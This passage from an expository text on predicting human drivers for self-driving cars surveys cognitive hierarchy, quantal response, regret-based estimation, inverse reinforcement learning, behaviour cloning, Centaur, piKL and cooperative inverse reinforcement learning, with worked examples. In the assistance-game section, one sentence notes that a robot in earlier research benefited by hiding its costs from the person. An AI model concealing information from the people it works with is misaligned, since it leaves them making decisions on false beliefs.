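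It also seems unlikely that a person would think everyone else reasons exactly one step less. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, a level-m player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The population follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-m player knows the relative sizes of f(0) to f(m − 1) but assumes that nobody reasons as far as she does.

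Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended τ = 1.5. At that value, a level-2 driver thinks 40% of cars are level 0 and 60% are level 1, so she expects a car to Go 20% of the time. That is just below 3/14, the point where Going stops being worthwhile, so she Goes. But Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted τ to data from ten experimental studies and estimated it to be between 0.51 and 0.59. At τ = 0.55, a level-2 driver expects a car to Go 32% of the time and Yields, as do all higher levels. Across the population, 64% of drivers Yield at τ = 1.5 and 71% at τ = 0.55.

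In 1994, Stahl and Wilson combined limited reasoning with errors that reduce payoffs, in a model that Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k. Level-1 players respond quantally to random play. Level-2 players respond quantally to level-1 players, but may misjudge the level-1 players' λ. The model has five parameters: the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, a λ for each, and the λ that level-2 players attribute to level 1.

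In noisy introspection, which Goeree and Holt proposed in 2004, a player's reasoning gets noisier with each step instead of stopping at a fixed level. Her own choice has sensitivity λ, her forecast of the other player's choice has λ/t, her forecast of the other's forecast has λ/t², and so on, with t greater than 1. Forecasts far enough along this chain are close to random, so the calculation converges on a single prediction.

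Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer connect the two families of models in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* by letting λ vary between people. If everyone knows how λ varies, the result is a form of QRE. If everyone underestimates how responsive others are, the result is a broader model that includes cognitive hierarchy as a special case.

### Relying on a few past encounters

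People who play a game many times can learn from experience instead of reasoning about one another. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared three models of such people with QRE and Nash equilibrium. The three models describe the frequencies at which play settles, not the learning itself. In the experiment, 864 students each played one of twelve two-by-two games for 200 rounds, against opponents who changed at random.

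To see how they differ, suppose cars Go in 30% of merges. Yielding is then worth 0.3 to a driver and Going is worth −0.9, so a driver who best-responds always Yields.

In action-sampling equilibrium, the driver recalls n actions that other cars took and best-responds to those. If cars Go with probability q, she Goes with probability

P(Go) = the sum over k from 0 to n of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) × α(k).

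C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. α(k) is 1 if Going is better against a sample in which k cars Went, 0 if it is worse and ½ if the two are equal. With n = 12 she Goes if at most two of the twelve cars Went. This happens about 25% of the time when q is 30%, so she often Goes when she should not, because her sample happened to include few cars that Went. In equilibrium the same equation holds for the cars. If both sides behave alike, each Goes about 29% of the time.

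Osborne and Rubinstein's payoff-sampling equilibrium (1998) requires less of the driver, who does not have to think about the other cars. She recalls n times she Went and n times she Yielded, adds up her payoffs from each, and repeats the action with the higher total. With n = 6, one collision in six attempts still leaves her with 5 × 3 − 10 = 5, while six Yields usually earn her about 2. She therefore reliably Yields only when she recalls at least two collisions, and she Goes about 42% of the time.

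In impulse-balance equilibrium, the driver looks back at each merge and feels an impulse towards the other action if it would have earned more. Losses count twice as much as gains. Selten and Chmura define a loss as any shortfall below the amount a player could have guaranteed herself with a single action, which is 0 for this driver because she can always Yield. They apply the weighting by halving every gain above that amount, so the driver's payoff of 3 becomes 1.5, her payoff of 1 becomes 0.5, and −10 stays as it is.

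If she Goes and meets a car that is also Going, she feels an impulse of 10.5 towards Yielding. If she Yields to a car that also Yields, she feels an impulse of 1.5 towards Going. The impulses balance when

P(Go) × 0.3 × 10.5 = P(Yield) × 0.7 × 1.5,

which gives P(Go) = 25%. (Selten and Chmura restrict the concept to games whose only equilibrium is mixed. The merge also has pure equilibria, but the arithmetic is the same.)

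Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, and Selten and Chmura reported that it matched their data best. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected errors in the calculations and concluded that Nash equilibrium fitted worst and the other four concepts about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance owes much of its success to the double weight on losses, since the other behavioural concepts beat it on earlier experiments once they included loss aversion too. Selten, Chmura and Goerg replied that the two sampling models still did better than QRE.

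### Players who are still learning

The sampling models and impulse balance assume that behaviour has settled. That is a poor description of search advertising, where companies bid for positions beside the results. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, note that the popularity of search terms keeps changing and the platform constantly runs experiments. They assume only that a bidder does almost as well over time as it would have done by repeating its best single bid. The shortfall is the bidder's regret. Over T rounds,

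regret_i = max over a′ of [(1/T) × Σ_t u_i(a′, a_−i^t)] − (1/T) × Σ_t u_i(a_i^t, a_−i^t),

where a_i^t is what player i did in round t and a_−i^t is what the others did. A player in a stable Nash equilibrium has no regret, so this assumes less than equilibrium does. The player needs no correct beliefs about anyone, and many simple learning algorithms achieve low regret without them.

For example, a driver might Go in 20% of merges while cars Go in 30%, regardless of what she does. She earns 0.06 on average. She would have earned 0.30 by always Yielding, so her regret is 0.24.

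An analyst can use this to infer payoffs. Suppose he knows everything in the table except c, the driver's loss in a collision. Her regret is zero only if c = 6. If he allows her a regret of up to 0.24, c could be anything from 5 to 10. Nekipelov and colleagues use the term "rationalizable set" for the combinations of value and allowed regret that fit the data. They applied the method to Microsoft's search auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below what a click was worth to them. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings but a good deal on most, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on the latter.

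A natural way to get a single estimate is to take the value that gives the least regret. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, object that people never optimise exactly. They average over all possible values x and give more weight to those that imply less regret:

estimate = Σ_x x × exp(−λ × regret(x)) / Σ_x exp(−λ × regret(x)).

In one of Selten and Chmura's games, a player chose Up or Down while an opponent chose Left or Right. Up earned the player x against Left and 0 against Right, and Down earned 9 against Left and 10 against Right. In one session, the players chose Up and Left 7% of the time, Up and Right 4%, Down and Left 61%, and Down and Right 28%. If we assume a Nash equilibrium, we estimate x as 13.7. If we instead choose the whole number that minimises regret, we get 13.

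Regret rises by 0.61 for every unit that x exceeds the Nash estimate, but by only 0.07 for every unit it falls below. A player with a lower x would have lost very little by playing this way, so lower values are more plausible than higher ones. With λ = 3, the quantal regret estimate is 10.2, compared with a true value of 10. The method also had a smaller average error on the rest of the data.

Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in payoff that players would care about. They set Δ to about 3% of a typical payoff. A very large λ gives the least-regret estimate again, and a λ near zero makes the data irrelevant.

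### Can these models fit anything?

A model with free parameters may fit the data only because it could have fitted almost any data. In the general version of QRE, each player adds a random error, zero on average, to the expected utility of every action and takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of these errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that an analyst who is free to choose the distribution can make QRE match any behaviour in any single game.

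For example, suppose drivers who see the machine Going still Go nine times in ten. Let the error on Going be +12 with probability 0.9 and −108 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, and let Yielding have no error. Going then seems worth 2 nine times in ten, more than the 1 from Yielding, so the model matches the observed crash rate exactly.

Goeree and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this proof by restricting the model. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, the probabilities change continuously with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the drivers above. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, instead derive inequalities that choices must satisfy under QRE whatever the distribution of errors, and test these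 inequalities against laboratory data.

The logit version is much stricter, but it can still be too loose in a small game. In the symmetric merge, some value of λ will fit any rate of Going between 21% and 50%, so a good fit to a single rate in that range provides almost no information. Researchers have also added parameters when a model failed. Haile and colleagues cite a 2000 study that proposed a separate λ for each player after one λ could not fit both players in a set of asymmetric games.

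*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures how flexible such models are by fitting them to arbitrary, made-up behaviour. The score is 0 for a model that can match anything and near 1 for one that can match very little. Level-1 reasoning with logit errors scored 0.930, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy 0.915, and a hierarchy with logit errors 0.822. The objection is therefore much weaker against these models than against QRE with unrestricted errors.

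Even a strict model may need different parameter values in different games. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states that multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted λ by s. The size of the stakes also matters. We fitted λ = 0.077 to a 70% yielding rate by assuming that a collision costs the driver 10. If we keep that λ but raise the cost to 100, the model predicts that 99.96% of drivers will Yield.

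Selten and Chmura knew of no theory that connects λ to the structure of a game, so they looked for a single value to fit all twelve of their games, and published 8.84. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) uses the corrected figure of 1.05.

The best reply to both complaints is to fit the parameters on some games and test them on others. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, after converting all payoffs to cents. They divided the games into ten groups, fitted each model to nine groups, and measured how much probability it assigned to people's choices in the tenth, where a model overfitted to the other nine would do badly. They tested on each group in turn and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new divisions.

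Quantal level-k predicted best overall. Neither QRE nor the models of limited reasoning consistently beat the other, which suggests that limited reasoning and errors that lower a player's payoff are separate features of behaviour. But the fitted values of quantal level-k's five parameters were inconsistent with the psychological assumptions behind them, and a variant with fewer parameters predicted better. Estimates also changed when Wright and Leyton-Brown left out some of the games, so overfitting was a real risk.

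The held-out games were still similar to the others, since all were one-off matrix games between two players, mostly for small sums. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a language model was given descriptions of how people behave in one family of games to help it simulate people in another. The families included bargaining and public goods games. The descriptions worked best in the family they came from. Some transfers did worse than an uninformed baseline, and a transfer that worked in one direction did not always work in reverse.

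Merging in traffic resembles a matrix game even less than bargaining does, and a λ fitted to payoffs in cents cannot be converted to a scale that measures the harm of a collision. The designer of a self-driving car could still borrow the form of a behavioural model from laboratory experiments, but would have to fit its parameters to data on drivers.

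## The case for learning from observed behaviour

Researchers who learn from data model the 70% rate at which drivers yield, even if nobody can explain it. Recorded merges reflect people's mistakes, habits and local customs, which a game theorist has to add by assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that statistical methods cannot account for people who anticipate one another. But the recorded drivers were anticipating other cars, so the data include the effects of that anticipation, at least for the kinds of car they met.

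Some of these researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the records what people want. Others predict actions directly and make no claim about what people want. The choice matters most when circumstances change.

### Inferring a reward

Suppose a car is edging into a lane, and a driver behind it can brake, hold her speed or accelerate. An analyst describes each option by two features, the number of seconds she loses and a numerical score for the risk she takes. He has records of ten drivers in this position.

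| | Seconds lost | Risk | Drivers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brakes** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Holds speed** | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Accelerates** | 0 | 3 | 2 |

He assumes that a driver's reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features,

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w_time × (seconds lost) + w_risk × (risk),

and wants to find the weights. As in inverse game theory, too many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed. The analyst usually makes progress by assuming that drivers are Boltzmann-rational:

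P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ′)) over every path ξ′ she could take.

This is the logit rule from quantal response, applied to whole paths. The analyst can set λ to 1, since its value only fixes the units of the weights. Each set of weights then gives each path a probability, which the analyst can compare with the records.

One way to do so is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights and, after observing paths ξ₁ to ξ_n, updates it by

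P(w | ξ₁, …, ξ_n) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξ_n | w).

Suppose he thinks a particular driver is equally likely to be balanced or hurried. A balanced driver has a weight of −1.10 on both seconds and risk, and a hurried driver has −2.20 on seconds and −1.10 on risk. A balanced driver brakes 20% of the time, holds her speed 60% and accelerates 20%. A hurried driver brakes about 2% of the time, holds her speed 49% and accelerates 49%. If this driver accelerates on two occasions, the probability that she is hurried rises from 50% to 86%. If she then brakes, it falls to 35%, because a hurried driver rarely brakes.

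The other way is to look for the single set of weights that makes all the records most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the steps. The log-likelihood of the records is

L(w) = Σ_i [w · φ(ξ_i) − log Z(w)],

and its slope, divided by the number of records, is

(average features in the records) − (average features that the model expects under w).

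The ten drivers lost 1.2 seconds on average and ran an average risk of 1.2. If both weights start at zero, the model treats all three paths as equally likely and predicts an average of 1.33 for both time lost and risk. The slope is therefore −0.13 for both weights, so the analyst lowers them. He repeats the calculation until the model's averages match the recorded ones, at which point both weights are −1.10. Because the weights are equal, these drivers would accept one more unit of risk to save one second. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that L is concave, so he cannot get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest, and uses a version that adjusts the weights after each small batch of new records.

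*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy that matches the drivers' average features also earns their average reward, whatever their real weights are. But a real driver has thousands of possible paths, and many probability distributions over them would give the same averages. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. This distribution has exactly the Boltzmann form above, so the argument from entropy and the argument from noisy choice lead to the same calculation.

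The calculation is hard for real traffic because Z(w) is a sum over every possible path. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021), which learns a model of human drivers this way, replaces the expected features with those of the single most likely path. In the example, this would give 1 and 1 instead of the true averages of 1.2 and 1.2, so the search would not stop at the right weights. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that even the original 2008 algorithm does not always compute the expected features exactly.

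The analyst also needs to know or learn how the world responds to each action. The 2008 formula scores whole paths as if the driver chose even the outcomes that depended on luck. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what the driver could have known at the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this version as addressing one of the main theoretical drawbacks of the original.

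Analysts can use a neural network for the reward if they doubt that a weighted sum can describe what people want. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Wulfmeier and colleagues trained such a network, using the difference between observed and expected features as the error signal.

### The machine as part of the scenery

In these formulas, the sum Z(w) covers only the driver's paths. The machine's movements usually enter as a fixed part of the surroundings, so the analyst uses the path the machine actually took to measure the risk of accelerating, just as he would use the position of a parked lorry.

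This can distort the inferred reward. Suppose all drivers have the balanced weights of −1.10, but expect the merging car to back off half the time. They then count only half the risk that the analyst wrote in the table, and about 46% of them accelerate. If the analyst uses the full risk, he will infer a weight on risk of −0.55 and conclude that drivers care half as much about safety as they do, because he left out their belief about the machine. An inverse game, such as the ones Peters solves, would include the machine's side, but requires the analyst to assume that the records come from an equilibrium.

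### Predicting actions without a reward

Behaviour cloning leaves out the reward altogether. The analyst collects pairs of situations and actions, (s, a), and trains a model to give high probability to the recorded action in each situation. As *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) writes it, he looks for

the θ that maximises Σ log π_θ(a | s) over all the recorded pairs,

where π_θ is the model and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. If ten drivers faced the same situation and seven yielded, the sum is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.70. The simplest clone is therefore just the recorded frequency. A neural network extends this to situations that never recur exactly, because it gives similar predictions for similar situations.

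For continuous actions, such as pressure on a brake pedal, designers often minimise the squared error instead. The clone then predicts the average action. This works badly if half the drivers brake hard and half accelerate, because the average is to keep a steady speed, which none of them did.

The method dates from the late 1980s. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes how researchers trained a small drone to fly along a forest trail. They mounted cameras on a hiker and labelled each image with the direction the hiker walked. The drone learned to choose a direction from its own camera images and managed to fly down the trail.

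A clone performs worst in situations that are missing from the records. Once a cloned driver drifts slightly out of its lane, it is in a position that real drivers rarely get into, so the model has little data on what to do next and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose a clone makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000. If it recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course in a 100-step drive. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off course.

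*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) states the corresponding bound. For H steps, |S| possible situations and N recorded demonstrations, the clone falls short of the expert by at most about

|S| × H² / N.

A standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the procedure: run the clone, ask an expert for the correct action in each situation the clone reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. The bound then becomes μ × |S| × H / N, where μ limits how much worse a single mistake can make the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. If some mistakes cannot be corrected, asking the expert may not help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no such algorithm can beat plain cloning. The method is also hard to use with people, since someone would have to ask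 drivers what they would do in thousands of awkward positions that the clone got into.

Theorists have since found that the effect of H depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the choice of training objective matters, and that most experiments favouring DAgger did not separate its effect from that of the objective. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises the theory for both kinds of action. If actions are discrete, a better objective can remove the dependence on H entirely. In continuous control, which includes steering and braking, errors can grow exponentially with H, and no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this.

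How much this matters depends on how far ahead the machine has to predict. A car that predicts a driver's movements over the next tenth of a second can start each prediction from her actual position, so earlier errors don't carry over. If it plans five seconds ahead, every step after the first relies on the clone's own predictions.

### Networks that read the payoffs

A driving clone usually gets positions and speeds as its input, but not the payoffs. Researchers can instead give a neural network the payoffs of a game and train it to predict how often people choose each action. For the merge, the input would be the eight numbers in the payoff table and the output the share of drivers who choose Go. Researchers do not have to assume best responses, levels of reasoning or any particular form of error.

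This requires many different games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports an experiment with more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player matrix games, compared with Wright and Leyton-Brown's 142. The researchers recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 games each and collected over 90,000 decisions. They used machine learning to find systematic patterns that existing models had missed, then built an interpretable model that predicts almost as well as the machine-learning algorithm. So a network of this kind can also help theorists by showing how much of people's behaviour is predictable and where a theory falls short.

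But the designer of a self-driving car still has to guess the payoffs or infer them from behaviour. The participants were also playing each game for the first time, so the model does not cover what they would have learned by playing it repeatedly.

### Language models as predictors of people

Large language models can take in a description of almost any task, so one model might be able to predict human behaviour in general. In 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They translated 160 psychology experiments into plain text to make a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened before it. Training changed only a small set of added parameters, equal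 to 0.15% of the original model's size, and left the original model frozen. It counted errors only on the people's choices, so that the model did not also learn to write instructions.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which such models were available.

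Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. One was a familiar experiment whose story had magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, people chose among three options, whereas the closest experiments in Psych-101 had two. On that task, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98 (lower is better). The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) reports six further tests, including economic games and moral decisions. Still, Psych-101 consists mostly of slot machine, lottery, memory and categorisation tasks, so it provides much less evidence about how people respond to someone else.

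Critics dispute what Centaur learned. People's choices in a long experiment tend to follow patterns, and a model can exploit these without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still beat specialised models when researchers removed the task, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when researchers removed the history of choices. Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that the model's failure to understand instructions is a fundamental limitation.

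*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) offers some evidence that such models do not rely only on shortcuts. Across 32 experiments in which researchers removed the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback or the choice history, the information that mattered varied with the task. It also found that larger models predicted no better than smaller ones on experiments like those in the training data, but transferred better to new ones.

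*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) makes a criticism that is more serious for a machine that has to plan. It distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice from her real history and generating a sequence of choices without a real person's choices to go on. A rule that she will repeat her last choice can score well on prediction and still be useless for generating behaviour, because the choice never changes. Similarly, a forecast that a driver will do what she did a tenth of a second ago is nearly always right, but the machine cannot use it to predict when she will brake.

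Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapped after 50 rounds. When Centaur had to continue from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without the extra training had predicted choices less accurately than Centaur, but it adapted more realistically when it made its own choices. The comparison data came from a standard model of learning, not from people, so the result is less direct evidence of how either model compares with human behaviour.

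Another of their tests did use human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find, but Centaur did not do this when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. Both results can be correct because the two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without showing the effect that the experiment was designed to detect.

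Some critics object that accurate prediction does not explain how the mind works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) examines this limit while granting that Centaur and its dataset are valuable contributions. A car designer does not need an explanation, provided the predictions are accurate in the situations the car will encounter.

Another limitation is that two people may respond differently to the same machine. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses this by training a model on pairs of experiments to predict what a person will do in one from what she did in the other. On held-out data, the model's average negative log-likelihood was 0.11 lower than Centaur's.

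### Instructions that carry over to new games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) write instructions that tell a language model what kind of person to simulate, then search for the mixture of instructions whose simulated answers best match human data. They do not retrain the model.

A search like this can find instructions that fit for the wrong reason. Suppose people who can share $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. A model instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them perfectly, and will also match other people in the same experiment. But the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might fit the $20 experiment equally well, and can still apply when there is $5 to share. Manning and Horton conclude that researchers should draw the instructions from a theory of the behaviour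 and test them on a different game from the one used to choose them.

They began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice, but someone who expects that should ask for 19, and someone who expects 19 should ask for 18. Level-k theory models this kind of reasoning, so their instructions to the language model described different depths of it. They used fewer than 200 human observations to choose the mixture of instructions. On four new games with smaller numbers, the mixture reduced the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with the same model without the instructions. Instructions based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes fitted one version of the game but not others.

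Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. Some of the games were cooperative and others zero-sum. In the average game, their simulated players gave the actions people chose 1.54 times as much probability as the language model did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium. They had fixed the simulated players' instructions months before they defined the games.

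This is strong evidence that a small amount of data can be very useful when a theory guides its use. It is also more encouraging than the mixed results of transfer between families of games in *Designing Behavioral Profiles*. But Manning and Horton's games all derive from the original money-request game, and their statistical guarantee covers only the family they had defined. The researchers also supplied the theory, so the result supports combining theory with data more than it supports relying on data alone.

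### Keeping close to the clone while pursuing a goal

piKL combines a cloned policy with a utility function. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for games where clones predict people well but play worse than the people they copy. They assume that a player wants a high payoff but is reluctant to depart from what people usually do. Let τ be the cloned policy, which they call the anchor. The player chooses the policy π that maximises

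(expected utility of π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as they move apart. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so u(a) − λ × log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

In piKL, a large λ keeps the prediction close to the records, while in quantal response a large λ means nearly perfect play. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL becomes quantal response with a sensitivity of 1/λ.

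In the merge, a driver who sees the machine Going is better off by 11 if she Yields. The clone predicts that she Yields 70% of the time. With λ = 10,

P(Yield) = 0.7 × exp(1.1) / [0.7 × exp(1.1) + 0.3] = 0.875.

Moving from 70% to 87.5% raises her expected utility by 1.93 and incurs a penalty of 0.86. Moving all the way to 100% would raise it by 3.3 but incur a penalty of 3.57, leaving her worse off than at 70%.

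| λ | No limit | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver Yields | 70% | 80% | 87.5% | 95.5% | 99.999% |

The machine's best action can depend on λ. Going is only worthwhile if drivers Yield more than 85% of the time, so the machine should wait if it uses the clone's prediction and should Go at λ = 10. The best action changes at a λ of about 12.8. A designer therefore has to choose λ by testing the predictions against new data.

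When both players choose at once, each one's best policy depends on the other's. Jacob and colleagues solve this by simulating many rounds of play. In each round, a player calculates the average payoff that each action would have earned so far, and chooses actions with probabilities that approach values proportional to τ(a) × exp(average payoff/λ). They prove that this process converges to an equilibrium in which neither player could do better by changing policy, once the penalty for departing from the anchor is included.

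The anchor can also determine which equilibrium to expect. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car should follow the local convention even if another would work equally well. Suppose recorded drivers already in the lane Go 90% of the time and merging cars 10%. With λ = 10 for both sides, the merge has one equilibrium instead of three. In that equilibrium, the driver in the lane Goes 92% of the time and the merging car 4%.

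In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that looks ahead through possible moves and implicitly applies a similar penalty. The chess clones came from Maia, a family of programs other researchers had trained to imitate players at particular ratings. In chess, adding search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those around 1900. In Go, it raised the share from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the clones alone.

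The improvement in prediction is small, but its pattern fits the theory. Stronger players plan further ahead, so a clone that only maps positions to moves misses more of what they do. Search adds the information about consequences that the clone missed. A driver who sees a car cutting in front of her does not need to plan far ahead, so search may add much less to a model of her behaviour.

Later versions allow for different kinds of people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) replaces the single λ with a probability distribution over λ values, each representing a type of player. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of λ to model partners of varying skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi, then trains a program to respond well to all of them. It keeps the same clone as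 the anchor throughout, so the predictions don't drift from human conventions.

### What carries over to new goals

Suppose road engineers add an escape lane for the driver in the earlier example. Using it delays her by 1 second and exposes her to half a unit of risk. With both weights at −1.10, using the lane has a reward of −1.65, so inverse reinforcement learning predicts that 51% of drivers will use it, although no driver in the records had that option. If the driver is rushing someone to hospital, the analyst can double the weight on seconds and get a new forecast at once, whereas a clone of the original ten drivers can't produce either forecast.

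This ability depends on the assumptions behind the reward. A modest number of records may be enough to estimate a reward that is a weighted sum of features, but the analyst has to choose the right features and know how vehicles move. A neural network reduces the need to choose features but can lose the advantage over copying, as it did in Fu and colleagues' auctions. The inferred weights also may not reflect what drivers really want.

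Behaviour cloning needs records that cover the situations the machine will encounter, including those that follow mistakes. Maia used about 10 million chess games for each rating level. The designer does not have to know what people want, but can adjust the forecast for a change in their goals only if the records include people with different goals and the model receives those goals as an input. Networks that take payoffs as an input can make this adjustment for games similar to those in their training data. A language model can take a description of the new goal in words. Manning and Horton could use fewer than 200 observations only because their language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

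piKL needs both the clone's data and a utility function from some other source. A designer can put a new goal into the utility function, but the anchor still reflects behaviour under the old one. Suppose traffic slows down, collisions become less harmful, and the gap between Yielding and Going falls from 11 to 2. At λ = 10, piKL's forecast drops from 87.5% to 74%. It cannot fall below the recorded 70% while Yielding is still the better action, even though drivers yielded at that rate when a collision was far more dangerous. Quantal response with λ = 0.077, which fits the same 70%, predicts that only 54% would yield.

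## Treating the person as a partner whose goal is hidden

An assistance game combines the two approaches. The machine infers the person's goal from her actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and the person acts knowing that the machine is learning, as in an equilibrium model. The framework is for machines whose only purpose is to help someone, so it doesn't fit two strangers merging in traffic who each want to go first.

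Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave an early version of this approach in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In one example, a program helps a computer user reach a folder and sees every step she takes, but not which folder she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a player alongside the machine in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are simply performing a task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches never shows it where the spare coffee is.

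Their game consists of

- a set of states s,
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and another for the machine, A_R,
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state,
- reward parameters θ, which only the person sees,
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both sides know, and
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

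The person and the machine both try to maximize the expected value of Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ). The machine never observes this reward, so it estimates it from its beliefs about θ. Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot gained by hiding its costs from the person, but a machine in an assistance game has no costs of its own to hide. Both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns, even though the reward has no term for either.

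### Giving up a little to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and at the start every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.46. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.08, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that assumes she does what is best on her own will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 48.6 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.08 and gains her 1.4. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554) makes one of each.

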